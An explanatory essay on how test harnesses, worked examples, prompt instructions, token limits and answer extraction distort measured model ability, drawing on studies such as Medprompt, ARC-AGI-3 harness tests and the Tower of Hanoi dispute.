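ARC Prize has good reason to be wary of harnesses made for its benchmark. Before the release, it hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. In a variant of one game, TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. In another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness. The harness evidently supplied something that solved the first game but didn't help in the second, so 97.1% would be a poor estimate of the model's ability to learn unfamiliar games.

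The paper also concludes from this test that the format of the frames and the API was not limiting models' performance. The 97.1% result shows that Opus 4.6 could read the board and send valid actions, but not that deleting the reasoning and the oldest messages was harmless. The later tests suggest that these deletions hurt the performance of newer models.

Software companies have since published much higher scores using their own harnesses. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 completed every level with the company's software, and compares this result with the official 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the two scores appear to come from different games. The post refers to 25 games, which is the size of the public set, while the official score comes from the 55 semi-private ones. ARC Prize rejects public-set scores as a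 measure of progress because developers can study those games in advance. To demonstrate the problem, it released a harness that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human moves.

The Strands harness writes every board to a log file and lets the model search the file and write programs to analyse it. Its published code starts a fresh agent whenever it needs a new plan, so the agent apparently learns about earlier moves from files rather than from retained reasoning. That fits Lencevicius's finding that other forms of memory can replace much of what the official harness discards. But running code is a large advantage in itself, and neither the human testers nor the models in the Standard harness could do it.

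Strands describes its software as the same minimal harness that developers use for everyday products. The file and shell tools are general, but the code around them converts the game's grid to text, keeps the game's history and provides instructions for formatting the model's actions. By Chollet's test, the software contains knowledge of the benchmark's format, so the result would not qualify as an official score even if it came from the semi-private games.

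## Worked examples in the prompt: Medprompt and the first reasoning models

The official harness for ARC-AGI-3 held models back by deleting text they needed. Adding text to a prompt can also hold a model back, and few-shot prompts, which show the model solved examples before the question, may sometimes do this. Such examples raised GPT-4's scores on medical exams in 2023, but a year later they slightly lowered the scores of OpenAI's first reasoning model on most such exams.

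### Why prompts contained examples

A base model has learned only to continue text. After an exam question it may write an answer, but it may just as well write another exam question. Solved examples make an answer the likeliest continuation and show what form it should take. In early experiments that *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) describes, accuracy rose with both the size of the model and the number of examples. A few-shot prompt for school arithmetic might look like this:

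```
Question: A shelf holds 8 books and Mia adds 5. How many books are there now?
Answer: There were 8 books and Mia added 5, so there are 8 + 5 = 13. The answer is 13.
```

Question: A baker makes 24 rolls and sells 9. How many are left?
Answer:
```

The model writes whatever follows the last "Answer:". The solved example includes the working, so this is also a chain-of-thought prompt. The grading program uses the set phrase at the end to find the number.

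Even then, part of the benefit of worked examples came from their format. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), examples from a common-sense quiz raised scores on an arithmetic test considerably when both were multiple choice, but much less when the arithmetic test needed a different type of answer. Common-sense questions can't teach a model much arithmetic, so the model was probably learning how to present an answer.

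### Medprompt and GPT-4

Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, set out to see how far prompting alone could raise GPT-4's scores on medical exams. Their main test was MedQA, a set of 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Their method, Medprompt, works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question in a separate training set. The program keeps only the questions that GPT-4 answers correctly.
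2. An embedding model converts every question into a vector, a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. For each test question, the program finds the five training questions with the closest vectors. It places them, with GPT-4's reasoning and answers, before the test question.
4. GPT-4 answers the test question five times, with the options in a different order each time. The most frequent answer wins.

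The program measures how close two vectors u and v are by the cosine of the angle between them, (u · v) / (|u| |v|), which is 1 when they point the same way. It shuffles the options because GPT-4 tends to pick options in certain positions in the list. If the model is only guessing by position, shuffling spreads its votes over several answers, but an answer supported by good reasons should get votes in any order.

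Microsoft's *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models* shows how GPT-4's MedQA score rose as the researchers added each part.

| Prompt | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 81.7% | |
| Five random examples with answers only | 83.9% | +2.2 |
| Five random examples with GPT-4's reasoning | 87.3% | +3.4 |
| Five similar examples with GPT-4's reasoning | 88.4% | +1.1 |
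| The same, with five votes and shuffled options | 90.2% | +1.8 |

The gains depend partly on the order in which Nori and colleagues added the parts. They also held back 20% of the questions in each benchmark until they had finished designing the prompt. Across nine datasets, GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on the held-back questions and 90.6% on the rest, so the researchers had not simply tuned the prompt to the questions they could see.

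Simpler prompts had understated GPT-4's ability. With five fixed examples, it scored 81.4%, below the 86.5% of Med-PaLM 2, a model with extra medical training. With Medprompt, it scored higher than Med-PaLM 2.

Examples also worked better when GPT-4 had written the reasoning itself. Using five fixed examples and no voting, it scored 86.9% with its own explanations and 83.8% with those that clinical experts had written for Med-PaLM 2. GPT-4's explanations may have suited its strengths and weaknesses better, but they were also longer and more detailed, which may be enough to explain the difference.

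### o1-preview with and without examples

Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) tested the parts of Medprompt on o1-preview in *From Medprompt to o1*. They ran each setting three times because the model's answers vary between runs. Their five-example prompt showed questions with the correct answers but apparently no reasoning. The table gives the changes Microsoft published, in percentage points.

| Exam | No examples | Five random examples | Five similar examples | No examples, 15 votes |
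|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 94.9% | −1.4 | −2.2 | +1.1 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 94.6% | −1.1 | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 81.4% | 0.0 | +1.2 | +2.0 |
| US licensing exam, sample questions | 94.0% | −0.4 | −0.3 | +2.0 |
| US licensing exam, self-assessment | 91.8% | −1.0 | −0.6 | +1.3 |
| Japanese licensing exam, 2024 | 95.6% | +1.2 | +0.6 | +1.5 |

Voting helped on every exam, while the examples had small and inconsistent effects. The gain of 1.2 points on the Japanese exam amounts to only about three of its 275 questions. The clearest loss is on MedQA, where five similar examples raised the share of wrong answers from 5.1% to 7.3%.

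MedQA also allows the four-run comparison that most of the coding experiments lacked. Here, the old method is a prompt with five random examples and answers only, and the refitted method is a prompt with no examples. The interaction is

(94.9 − 93.5) − (81.7 − 83.9) = 1.4 − (−2.2) = 3.6 points

The 95% range, calculated as for CORE-Bench, is roughly 0 to 7 points and is probably somewhat too wide. The result is reasonable evidence that the examples were outdated, but the effect is much smaller than the differences between harnesses on CORE-Bench or ARC-AGI-3. An evaluator who kept the examples would still have found o1-preview far ahead of GPT-4.

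Written reasoning was the part of Medprompt's examples that had helped GPT-4 most, but Microsoft reported no results for o1-preview with reasoning in the examples. The comparison therefore doesn't show how o1-preview would have done on MedQA with Medprompt's full examples.

Nori and colleagues correctly label o1-preview's 96.0% on MedQA as a result without examples in the prompt, but that figure matches the score from voting across 15 runs. The average single run scored 94.9%. Both scores are well above the 90.2% that GPT-4 reached with Medprompt, which also used voting. The o1-preview and GPT-4 results are now mainly of historical interest. Even in 2024, the researchers suspected that o1-preview was close to the highest score MedQA allows, because some of its questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key.

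### Examples as a lesson in format

DeepSeek had similar doubts about examples when it released its reasoning model R1. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, cite DeepSeek's concern that such models are sensitive to prompts and that few-shot prompts might lower their scores. DeepSeek therefore evaluated R1 without examples. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) advises users to avoid few-shot prompts with R1 because they reduce performance on complex tasks. Neither work gives figures from DeepSeek's tests, so the size of the effect is unclear.

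In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue that worked examples now mainly show a model how to format its answer. They tested ordinary chat models, including the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K (1,319 school problems) and MATH (5,000 competition problems). Every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and some also included examples.

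At first, examples seemed to help on GSM8K. But the grading program was misreading many answers that the models gave without examples, and the examples had led them to write answers it could read. Once the researchers corrected the grading, the stronger models did about as well or better without examples. Older models such as Llama 2 7B and the very small Llama 3.2 1B still did much better with them. Because the corrected grading removed the advantage of a readable format, these weaker models were probably learning something from the examples about how to solve the problems.

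One would expect this pattern if stronger models stop benefiting from worked examples. It depends on a model's ability as well as its age, since Llama 3.2 1B was a recent model.

To find out what models learned from the examples, Cheng and colleagues replaced parts of them with "xxx" and used the original grading. Scores fell as they masked more, but even a leftover phrase introducing the answer helped. With everything masked, scores were about the same as without examples. In a separate test with corrected grading, they scrambled the examples or replaced the words with "XXX". In most cases Qwen2.5 models' scores barely changed, so the models apparently didn't need the content of the examples to solve the problems.

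The researchers' conclusion that strong models largely ignore the examples seems too strong, given their own data. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B made almost the same number of errors with eight examples as without. It missed 91 questions in both cases, another 92 only without examples, and another 91 only with them. The examples evidently changed many individual answers, even though the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

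### Large gains and large losses in similar models

Cheng and colleagues did not test reasoning models, but two other studies did and reached opposite conclusions. Both used distilled versions of R1, which are smaller existing models that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, found large gains. The next table shows their results on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a US maths competition for school students.

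| Distilled model | Labels in the prompt | No examples | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Question, Answer | 6.7% | 23.3% | 20.0% |
| 14B | Question, Answer | 6.7% | 36.7% | 33.0% |
| 32B | Question, Answer | 10.0% | 56.7% | 43.3% |
| 8B | User, Assistant | 36.7% | not listed | 23.3% |

The 32B model went from 3 correct answers to 17 with one example, which is too large a gain to be luck. But its score without examples is suspiciously low. Wang and colleagues measured 50.0% for the smaller 14B model without examples on the 2025 AIME, and the different exam year is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

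The prompt without examples contained only the problem and two labels. The researchers also used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the likeliest next token. Without examples, the 32B model wrote phrases such as "Wait" an average of 414 times per problem, probably because it was stuck in loops much of the time. With five examples, the average fell to 2.6. The examples may therefore have compensated for a poor test set-up, and better settings might have given the same benefit without them.

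The 8B model fits this explanation. It comes from the Llama family, and its prompt used chat-like labels. It did far better without examples than the larger models, and it lost 13 points when given five. However, that loss amounts to only four problems, and the model differs from the others in more than its prompt.

Wang and colleagues found large losses when they gave distilled R1 and Qwen3 models long solutions, written by R1, to problems similar to the test question. One example lowered scores on the 2025 AIME by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered them by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, three examples lowered scores by 4 to 8 points. Every model they tested did worse with examples, including the 32B model that had gained so much in the study by Ge and colleagues.

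The two studies used different exams, prompts and examples, so they don't directly contradict each other. Wang and colleagues' results are the better guide to a properly configured test because their models did reasonably well without examples. Ge and colleagues' results show that examples can still help when the rest of the set-up suits the model badly.

Wang and colleagues also tried to make the examples useful. In their method, the model compares the example with the test question and notes which techniques might carry over. It then solves the test question without seeing the example's solution. On the 2025 AIME, this raised the distilled 7B model from 42.0% to 48.0% and the 14B model from 50.0% to 54.0%. But a majority vote over three ordinary answers gave 46.7% and 51.3%. Over five runs of 30 problems each, the method's advantage over voting is only two to four correct answers out of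 150. Most of the improvement may therefore come from the extra computation rather than from the example.

### Three explanations for the harm

Cheng and colleagues isolated the effect of worked examples on format by experiment, at least in chat models. The explanations for why examples harm reasoning models have weaker support.

**Imitating short solutions.** A model that would normally reason at length may copy the brevity of the examples. When Ge and colleagues added examples to prompts for MATH problems, many of the correct solutions were only about 100 tokens long, which they attribute to imitation. But accuracy usually rose in their experiments, and the long solutions that Wang and colleagues used also hurt performance, so short examples can't be the whole explanation for the harm. Researchers could test this directly by giving a reasoning model the same example problems with short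 and with long solutions.

Wang and colleagues describe a case in which a model copied surface features of a worked example. Both the example and the test question involved arranging the digits 1 to 8. The example asked for two four-digit numbers as close together as possible, and its solution split the digits into two groups with sums of about 18. The test question was about divisibility by 22, but the model reused the two equal sums and got it wrong. Cases like this show that copying happens, but not how much of the loss it causes.

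In another experiment, the researchers let the model reason with the example in view, then removed the example before the model gave its final answer. Scores were higher than when the example stayed in, but lower than when there was no example at all. So some of the harm occurs when the model answers, and the rest probably occurs earlier, while it reasons. The experiment can't show whether copying caused the harm at either stage.

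If examples do harm because they are similar to the test question, random examples should do less harm. That was true for o1-preview on MedQA, but it did slightly better with similar examples on four of the other five exams.

**Unfamiliar prompts.** A reasoning model may rarely have seen several solved problems before a question during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training on examples of conversational reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning and further rounds of training. Wang and colleagues point out that scores fell even though the distilled models had learned from R1's solutions and the style of the examples was therefore familiar. But the layout of the prompt could still have been unfamiliar. Researchers could test this by replacing the examples with meaningless text of the same length. When Cheng and colleagues did so with chat models, scores barely changed, but reasoning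 models might respond differently.

All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may be quite different for current models.

### Examples that supply missing information

Examples can still help a reasoning model when they contain something it can't work out from the question. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the full R1 model sorted Amazon reviews into five levels, from very negative to very positive, and scored 76.77% without examples and 91.29% with 30. Examples can show a model where the line between four-star and five-star reviews falls in a particular dataset, which it can't determine exactly by reasoning.

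*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) reports that, for chat models, adding examples to the prompt mostly did not change which tasks benefited from step-by-step reasoning. One exception was a task about allocating people to teams, where step-by-step reasoning helped only when the prompt included examples, probably because they explained a complicated final step more clearly than the instructions did.

An evaluator who took the advice against few-shot prompts as a general rule would have understated R1 by 14.5 points on the Amazon reviews.

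## Instructions to think step by step and to be thorough

Many test prompts contain general instructions, such as "think step by step" or "check everything carefully". These look harmless, so evaluators easily carry them over from one model to the next. An outdated instruction can lower a new model's accuracy, or make the model less consistent, so that it answers the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on another. It can also use up tokens and time without changing accuracy, which lowers the score only if the test has a tight limit.

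### Why an average can hide inconsistency

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 questions ten times each. Without an instruction, the model always gets the same 60 right and the other 40 wrong. With the instruction, it gets 75 questions right eight times out of ten and always fails the other 25. The average score is 60% in both cases, but the scores would differ under other scoring rules.

| Scoring rule | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
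|---|---|---|
| Average over all attempts | 60% | 60% |
| Question counts if right all ten times | 60% | 0% |
| Question counts if right at least once | 60% | 75% |

A company that needs dependable answers would drop the instruction, but an evaluator testing whether a model can do something dangerous at all might keep it, because one success may be enough to cause harm.

*Prompting Science Report 3* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested whether threatening a model or offering it a tip improves its answers. Neither made a significant difference overall on difficult benchmarks, including the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. But performance on some individual questions changed dramatically, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict which questions would be affected. Threats and tips are not requests for reasoning, so this result shows only that an average can stay the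 same while performance on individual questions changes greatly. An earlier report by the same group, *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, found that small changes to the prompt or the scoring method could produce very different results for the same model.

### "Let's think step by step"

In 2022, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* showed that adding the phrase "Let's think step by step" to a prompt could improve a model's reasoning without any solved examples. A chat model that writes out the steps first can use each one to work out the next, instead of having to produce the result in one go.

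The phrase did not help on every task, even with the models of that time. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) reports no overall gain from step-by-step prompts for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a version of the open model Alpaca. GPT-3.5 improved on some of the puzzles, but all three models did worse on others. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024), GPT-4 sometimes ignored the phrase or gave its reasons only after its answer. When a firmer instruction made it reason first, its judgements still matched people's less well than without the instruction. An instruction can therefore lower accuracy even when it isn't outdated.

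Telling a reasoning model to think step by step should add little, because the model already works through the problem before it answers. The instruction could still change the visible answer, for example by making the model state its result more clearly.

### A constraining prompt on GPT-4o and GPT-5

In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, Khan (2025) compared three prompts on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems that Cheng and colleagues also used. The first contained only the problem. The second added the step-by-step phrase and asked the model to give its reasoning and then a clear answer. The third, which Khan calls "Sculpting", told the model that it was a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and that it had to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, avoid outside common sense, show its arithmetic and label its final answer.

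| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini, 100 problems | GPT-4o, 100 problems | GPT-5, 100 problems | GPT-5, 1,317 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 86% | 88% | 97% | 94.00% |
| Plain step-by-step | 91% | 93% | 99% | 96.36% |
| Constraining | 93% | 97% | 97% | 94.00% |

Khan concludes that rules which keep GPT-4o on track become a hindrance to GPT-5. With the constraining prompt as the old method and the plain step-by-step prompt as the refitted one, the interaction on the 100 problems is

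(99 − 97) − (93 − 97) = 2 − (−4) = 6 points

Its 95% range is roughly −1 to 13 points if the runs are treated as independent, so chance could explain it. GPT-4o's four-point gain from the constraints is particularly uncertain because it amounts to only four problems.

The full set gives better evidence about GPT-5. The model made 79 errors with the constraining prompt and 48 with the plain one, a difference of 2.4 points (range about 0.7 to 4.0). But it also made 79 errors with no instruction, so the constraining prompt did no net harm. The step-by-step phrase still seemed to help, which fits poorly with the paper's title.

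Some of that help may come from how the answers were graded. Khan's program looks first for the label "Final Answer:", which only the constraining prompt required, then for a boxed answer, and otherwise takes the last number in the reply. Khan puts the program's success rate above 99%. If that holds for each prompt separately, misread answers explain at most 13 of the 31 problems that GPT-5 gained from the plain prompt.

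Khan argues that the constraining prompt does harm because GPT-5 takes its ban on common sense too literally. In one problem, Ben's phone is "two times older" than Suzy's one-year-old phone. GPT-5 took this to mean two years old with the plain prompt, but with the constraining prompt it added twice the age of Suzy's phone to the original year and got three. This explanation is plausible, but Khan classified only the errors on the 100 problems, where GPT-5 made only three with the constraining prompt.

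The examples for GPT-4o are less convincing. In one, the model has to continue the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12. The gaps between the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the next number should be 17, and GPT-4o gave that answer with the plain prompt. But the question is faulty, because it also states a rule that gives 18 and doesn't fit the listed numbers. Khan counts 17 as an error and credits the constraints with preventing it.

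Khan also ran each problem only once per prompt, so the study can't measure consistency. It covers one type of task and one company's models, and GPT-4o-mini is a smaller contemporary of GPT-4o rather than an earlier generation. Khan identifies GPT-5 as a preview version dated October 2024, about ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, which leaves some doubt about which model he tested.

### Cursor's instruction to be thorough

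Agents usually work under a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the developer places before every task. Developers wrote many of these instructions to make older models work harder. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* describes what happened when Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried GPT-5 with its existing prompt before the model's release.

Cursor used to tell the model, in a block labelled `maximize_context_understanding`, to "Be THOROUGH when gathering information" and to have the full picture before replying. It also invited the model to make more tool calls. According to OpenAI, this worked well with older models, which needed encouragement to look at enough of the code.

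GPT-5 gathered information thoroughly by default. On small tasks, an instruction to be thorough often led it to search repeatedly when it could have answered from the information it already had.

Cursor dropped `maximize_` from the label and softened the wording. In the new version, Cursor told the model to gather more information if it had made an edit that might only partly do the job and was not confident.

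Cursor reported that GPT-5 then made better decisions about when to search. Neither company published figures for the change, and OpenAI had an interest in showing customers how to get good results from its model. The guide does report that a different change, retaining reasoning, raised GPT-5's score on a customer-service benchmark from 73.9% to 78.2%.

### How closer instruction-following can make old wording harmful

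A newer model can differ from an older one in what it does without being asked and in how strongly it reacts to being asked. To see how these differences combine, suppose a task needs five searches and the test allows ten.

| Model | Searches by default | Added by "be thorough" | Total | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 2 | 3 | 5 | Yes |
| Newer model that reacts as the older one did | 5 | 3 | 8 | Yes |
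| Newer model that follows instructions more closely | 5 | 6 | 11 | No |

The older model needs the instruction to do enough searches. In the middle row, the instruction adds three unnecessary searches but doesn't affect the score. In the bottom row, the model runs out of searches on a task it could have finished without the instruction. Without the limit, the model would succeed, but it would use more than twice as many searches as necessary.

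Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models to follow instructions more precisely than earlier generations. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than previous models, so wording meant to make a model use a tool more often may now make it use the tool too often. The next table gives examples from that guide and from Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*. The examples are advice to customers and aren't backed by published measurements.

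| Old instruction | Effect on the newer model | Anthropic's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when…" | Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may use the tool too often | "Use this tool when…" |
| "If in doubt, use [tool]" | Opus 4.6 uses the tool when it doesn't need to | Say when the tool would be useful |
| Include a final verification step | Opus 5 checks its work more than necessary | Remove the instruction |
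| "Only report high-severity issues" | Opus 5 may leave out other bugs it has found | Ask for everything and filter the list separately |

The last row matters most for capability tests. If a benchmark counts the bugs that a model reports, a model that obeys the old instruction could find more bugs than one that ignores it and still score lower.

Instructions in a prompt may also contradict each other, because developers often add them one at a time as they notice failures. In an example invented by OpenAI, a prompt for booking medical appointments forbids booking without the patient's recorded consent, but also tells the model to assign an urgent case the earliest slot without contacting the patient. GPT-5 can use a lot of reasoning trying to reconcile such instructions, where another model might simply follow one of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding* calls trouble with vague or conflicting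 instructions a side effect of better instruction-following.

### Cutting most of Claude Code's system prompt

The closest thing to a 2026 measurement comes from an Anthropic engineer, who reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its own coding evaluations.

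Anthropic deleted one rule under which the model wrote no comments in code by default and never more than one short line. Anthropic had added it because older models often wrote incorrect comments, and accepted that the rule would sometimes be wrong, such as when complex code needed a longer explanation. In the new prompt, Anthropic instructs the model to match the style of the surrounding code, including how many comments it has. Anthropic had also found requests in which instructions from the system prompt, the user and other files conflicted about comments. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but had to think more carefully to do so.

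If the old prompt had been lowering these models' scores on Anthropic's tests, cutting it should have raised them, but Anthropic mentions no such gain. The most likely explanation is that most of the removed text had become unnecessary for these tests and was using tokens without lowering accuracy much. However, Anthropic did not publish the scores, the number of tasks or the number of repeats, so a moderate effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

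Anthropic also moved some instructions instead of discarding them. It put directions for code review and verification in separate files that the model opens when needed, and directions for using tools in the tool descriptions. The result therefore doesn't show that the model could do without all the text removed from the prompt. Anthropic also didn't publish a test of an older model with the shortened prompt, so the four-run comparison is again incomplete.

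### Requests for reasoning that trigger a refusal

Asking a recent Claude model to write out its reasoning can cause a failure unrelated to its ability. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that instructions to reproduce or explain the model's internal reasoning in its reply can trigger a refusal, because safety filters are meant to stop people from extracting it. Developers can have their software send refused requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

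An evaluator who reused an old step-by-step prompt might therefore record refusals as wrong answers. If the fallback were switched on, some answers credited to Fable 5 would come from Opus 4.8. Anthropic doesn't publish how often this happens. The phrase "Let's think step by step" may be safe on its own. But Khan's plain prompt also told the model to provide its reasoning first, which is closer to what Anthropic warns about. For its newest models, Anthropic recommends relying on the built-in reasoning. It still suggests step-by-step instructions for models running with reasoning switched off, if they accept such requests.

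### Newer models do not always need fewer instructions

Khan predicts that the best prompts will become simpler as models improve, but the developers' guides show a less regular pattern. Anthropic tells users of Opus 5 to remove instructions telling the model to verify its work with a subagent, a helper agent that the main model starts. For Fable 5, it recommends such instructions on long runs. A prompt tuned for one model may therefore be wrong for another of the same generation.

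Another example is telling the model how many tokens it has left, which the researcher modified Claude Code and Codex to do in METR's comparison of scaffolds. Anthropic advises against showing Fable 5 this count where possible, because in very long sessions it can occasionally lead the model to cut its work short or suggest a new session. If the software has to show the count, Anthropic suggests reassuring the model that it has plenty of room left. This is again advice rather than a published measurement, but evaluators could test it by running the same tasks with and without the count.

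OpenAI's newer models may also need more encouragement to continue without user input. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification instead of making an assumption. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation, and suggests telling it to persist until it has finished the task. OpenAI had suggested much the same for GPT-5 when developers wanted more autonomy. In tests without a user, such as METR's, a model that stops to ask may fail a task it could have completed. Evaluators who deleted their persistence instructions for an earlier model might need to restore them.

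## Token limits, sampling settings and answer extraction

Parts of a test other than the prompt can also lead it to understate a model's ability. Every test limits how much the model may write and has settings that control how it chooses each token, and usually a program finds the final answer in its reply. Many of the defaults date from chat models, which wrote much shorter replies than reasoning models do.

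### Answers cut off by the limit

Suppose a reasoning model attempts 1,000 questions and hits the token limit on 200 of them before it gives an answer. It gets 85% of the other 800 right, which is 680. With more room, it would have got 60% of the remaining 200 right, or another 120. The model therefore scores 68% instead of 80%. In general,

loss = share of questions cut off × accuracy the model would have had on them

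which here is 0.20 × 0.60, or 12 points.

Models usually write more when they find a question hard, so hard questions are the most likely to exceed the limit. The example therefore assumes 60% accuracy on the cut-off questions and 85% on the rest. Leaving out the unfinished answers would give a score of 85%, which is too high because it drops the hardest part of the test. From the original results alone, an evaluator can tell only that the score without a limit would be between 68% and 88%. Rerunning the 200 cut-off questions with a higher limit would narrow this range.

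An older chat model that gives short answers and gets 70% right would still score 70% under the same limit. It would appear 2 points better than the reasoning model, although it is 10 points worse.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) varied the output limit for three small reasoning models on maths problems and found their scores very sensitive to it. They also found that long answers were wrong more often than short ones, even when the model had finished them. Answers close to the limit of about 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong. Some of those would probably have been wrong at any limit, so raising a limit will often produce fewer extra correct answers than the number of unfinished ones suggests.

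Truncation was a problem before reasoning models. In *WizardMath scores on GSM8k are much lower on the new leaderboard*, a user of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, asked why the WizardMath models scored between 2 and 12 on its public leaderboard. The models' developers had reported 64 for the medium-sized version and 81 for the largest. In the stored results from October 2023, the user found that some failed answers broke off before the end. Truncation may not explain the whole gap, but no one could have found it from the scores alone.

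### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about token limits started with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple that tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that could be made gradually larger. One was Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles its length.

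The models had to list every move without tools. A simulator then carried out the moves, and a single illegal move failed the attempt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini did well with a few discs, but their accuracy fell to almost zero as discs were added. The researchers described this as a "complete accuracy collapse" and took it as a sign of basic limits in how such models reason.

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiment had mostly measured how much the models could write. He assumed 10 tokens per move and compared the length of a full solution with Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens for Claude and R1. The table also shows the chance that a model lists every move correctly. If it has the same chance p of getting each move right, its chance of getting all n moves right is p to the power of n. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits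 in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this calculation to explain why success drops so sharply.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a perfect list if p = 99% | If p = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | about 0 | 1.7% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | about 0 | 0.03% |

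Solutions for up to 12 discs fit within the token limit, but the models' accuracy collapsed at around eight. Reasoning also uses tokens, and Apple prompted the models to include complete lists of moves while they explored solutions. Even so, the limit is long enough to write out the eight-disc solution 25 times.

An earlier draft of Lawsen's reply seemed to explain the collapse much better. It assumed that models wrote out the whole list at every step, so 64,000 tokens would be enough for only six or seven discs. After readers pointed out that models don't do this, Lawsen corrected the calculation and acknowledged that most collapses happen well before the limit. He then argued that models choose to stop early. In someone else's replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to keep the answer short.

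In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 discs and replied that the models made mistakes long before reaching the token limit. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 or 50 of 255. With ten discs, it came within about the first 100 of 1,023. This is a good reply to both of Lawsen's explanations, because a model that hits a limit or stops early on its own leaves a list of moves that is correct up to the point where it ends.

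A transcript in *BeyondBench* (2025) shows this kind of failure in a small model, Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning mode off. The model was given a seven-disc puzzle, which takes 127 moves to solve. It made an illegal move at step 23, continued to step 63 and then wrote that all the discs were in place. A solution for six discs takes 63 moves.

The token limit therefore explains little of the collapse, but the collapse is not good evidence that reasoning suddenly breaks down. As the table shows, a model that gets 99% of moves right would solve 28% of seven-disc puzzles but less than 1% of nine-disc puzzles, even though it is no worse at choosing any single move. It would make its first mistake after about 100 moves on average, roughly where the models failed with ten discs. In Apple's data, though, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 discs after getting past move 100 with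 ten, so its error rate probably was not constant.

### Asking for a program or for fewer moves

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to give precise figures. This shows that the models knew the method. Shojaee and colleagues object that programs for this puzzle are common enough for models to have memorised them, and that they wanted to test whether a model can carry out a long series of steps itself. Both points are reasonable, because the two tests measure different abilities. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can get the puzzle solved should let it write and run a program, while one who wants to test exact execution should not.

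In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) kept the requirement to list moves but shortened each answer. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more discs. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle with only four discs, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

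Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer reached the limit, yet the models still collapsed by eight discs. The researchers also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time in a simulator that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. Both models did worse this way than when they wrote out the whole solution, because they kept returning to earlier positions. The researchers ran each test only once, so the exact point of collapse is uncertain.

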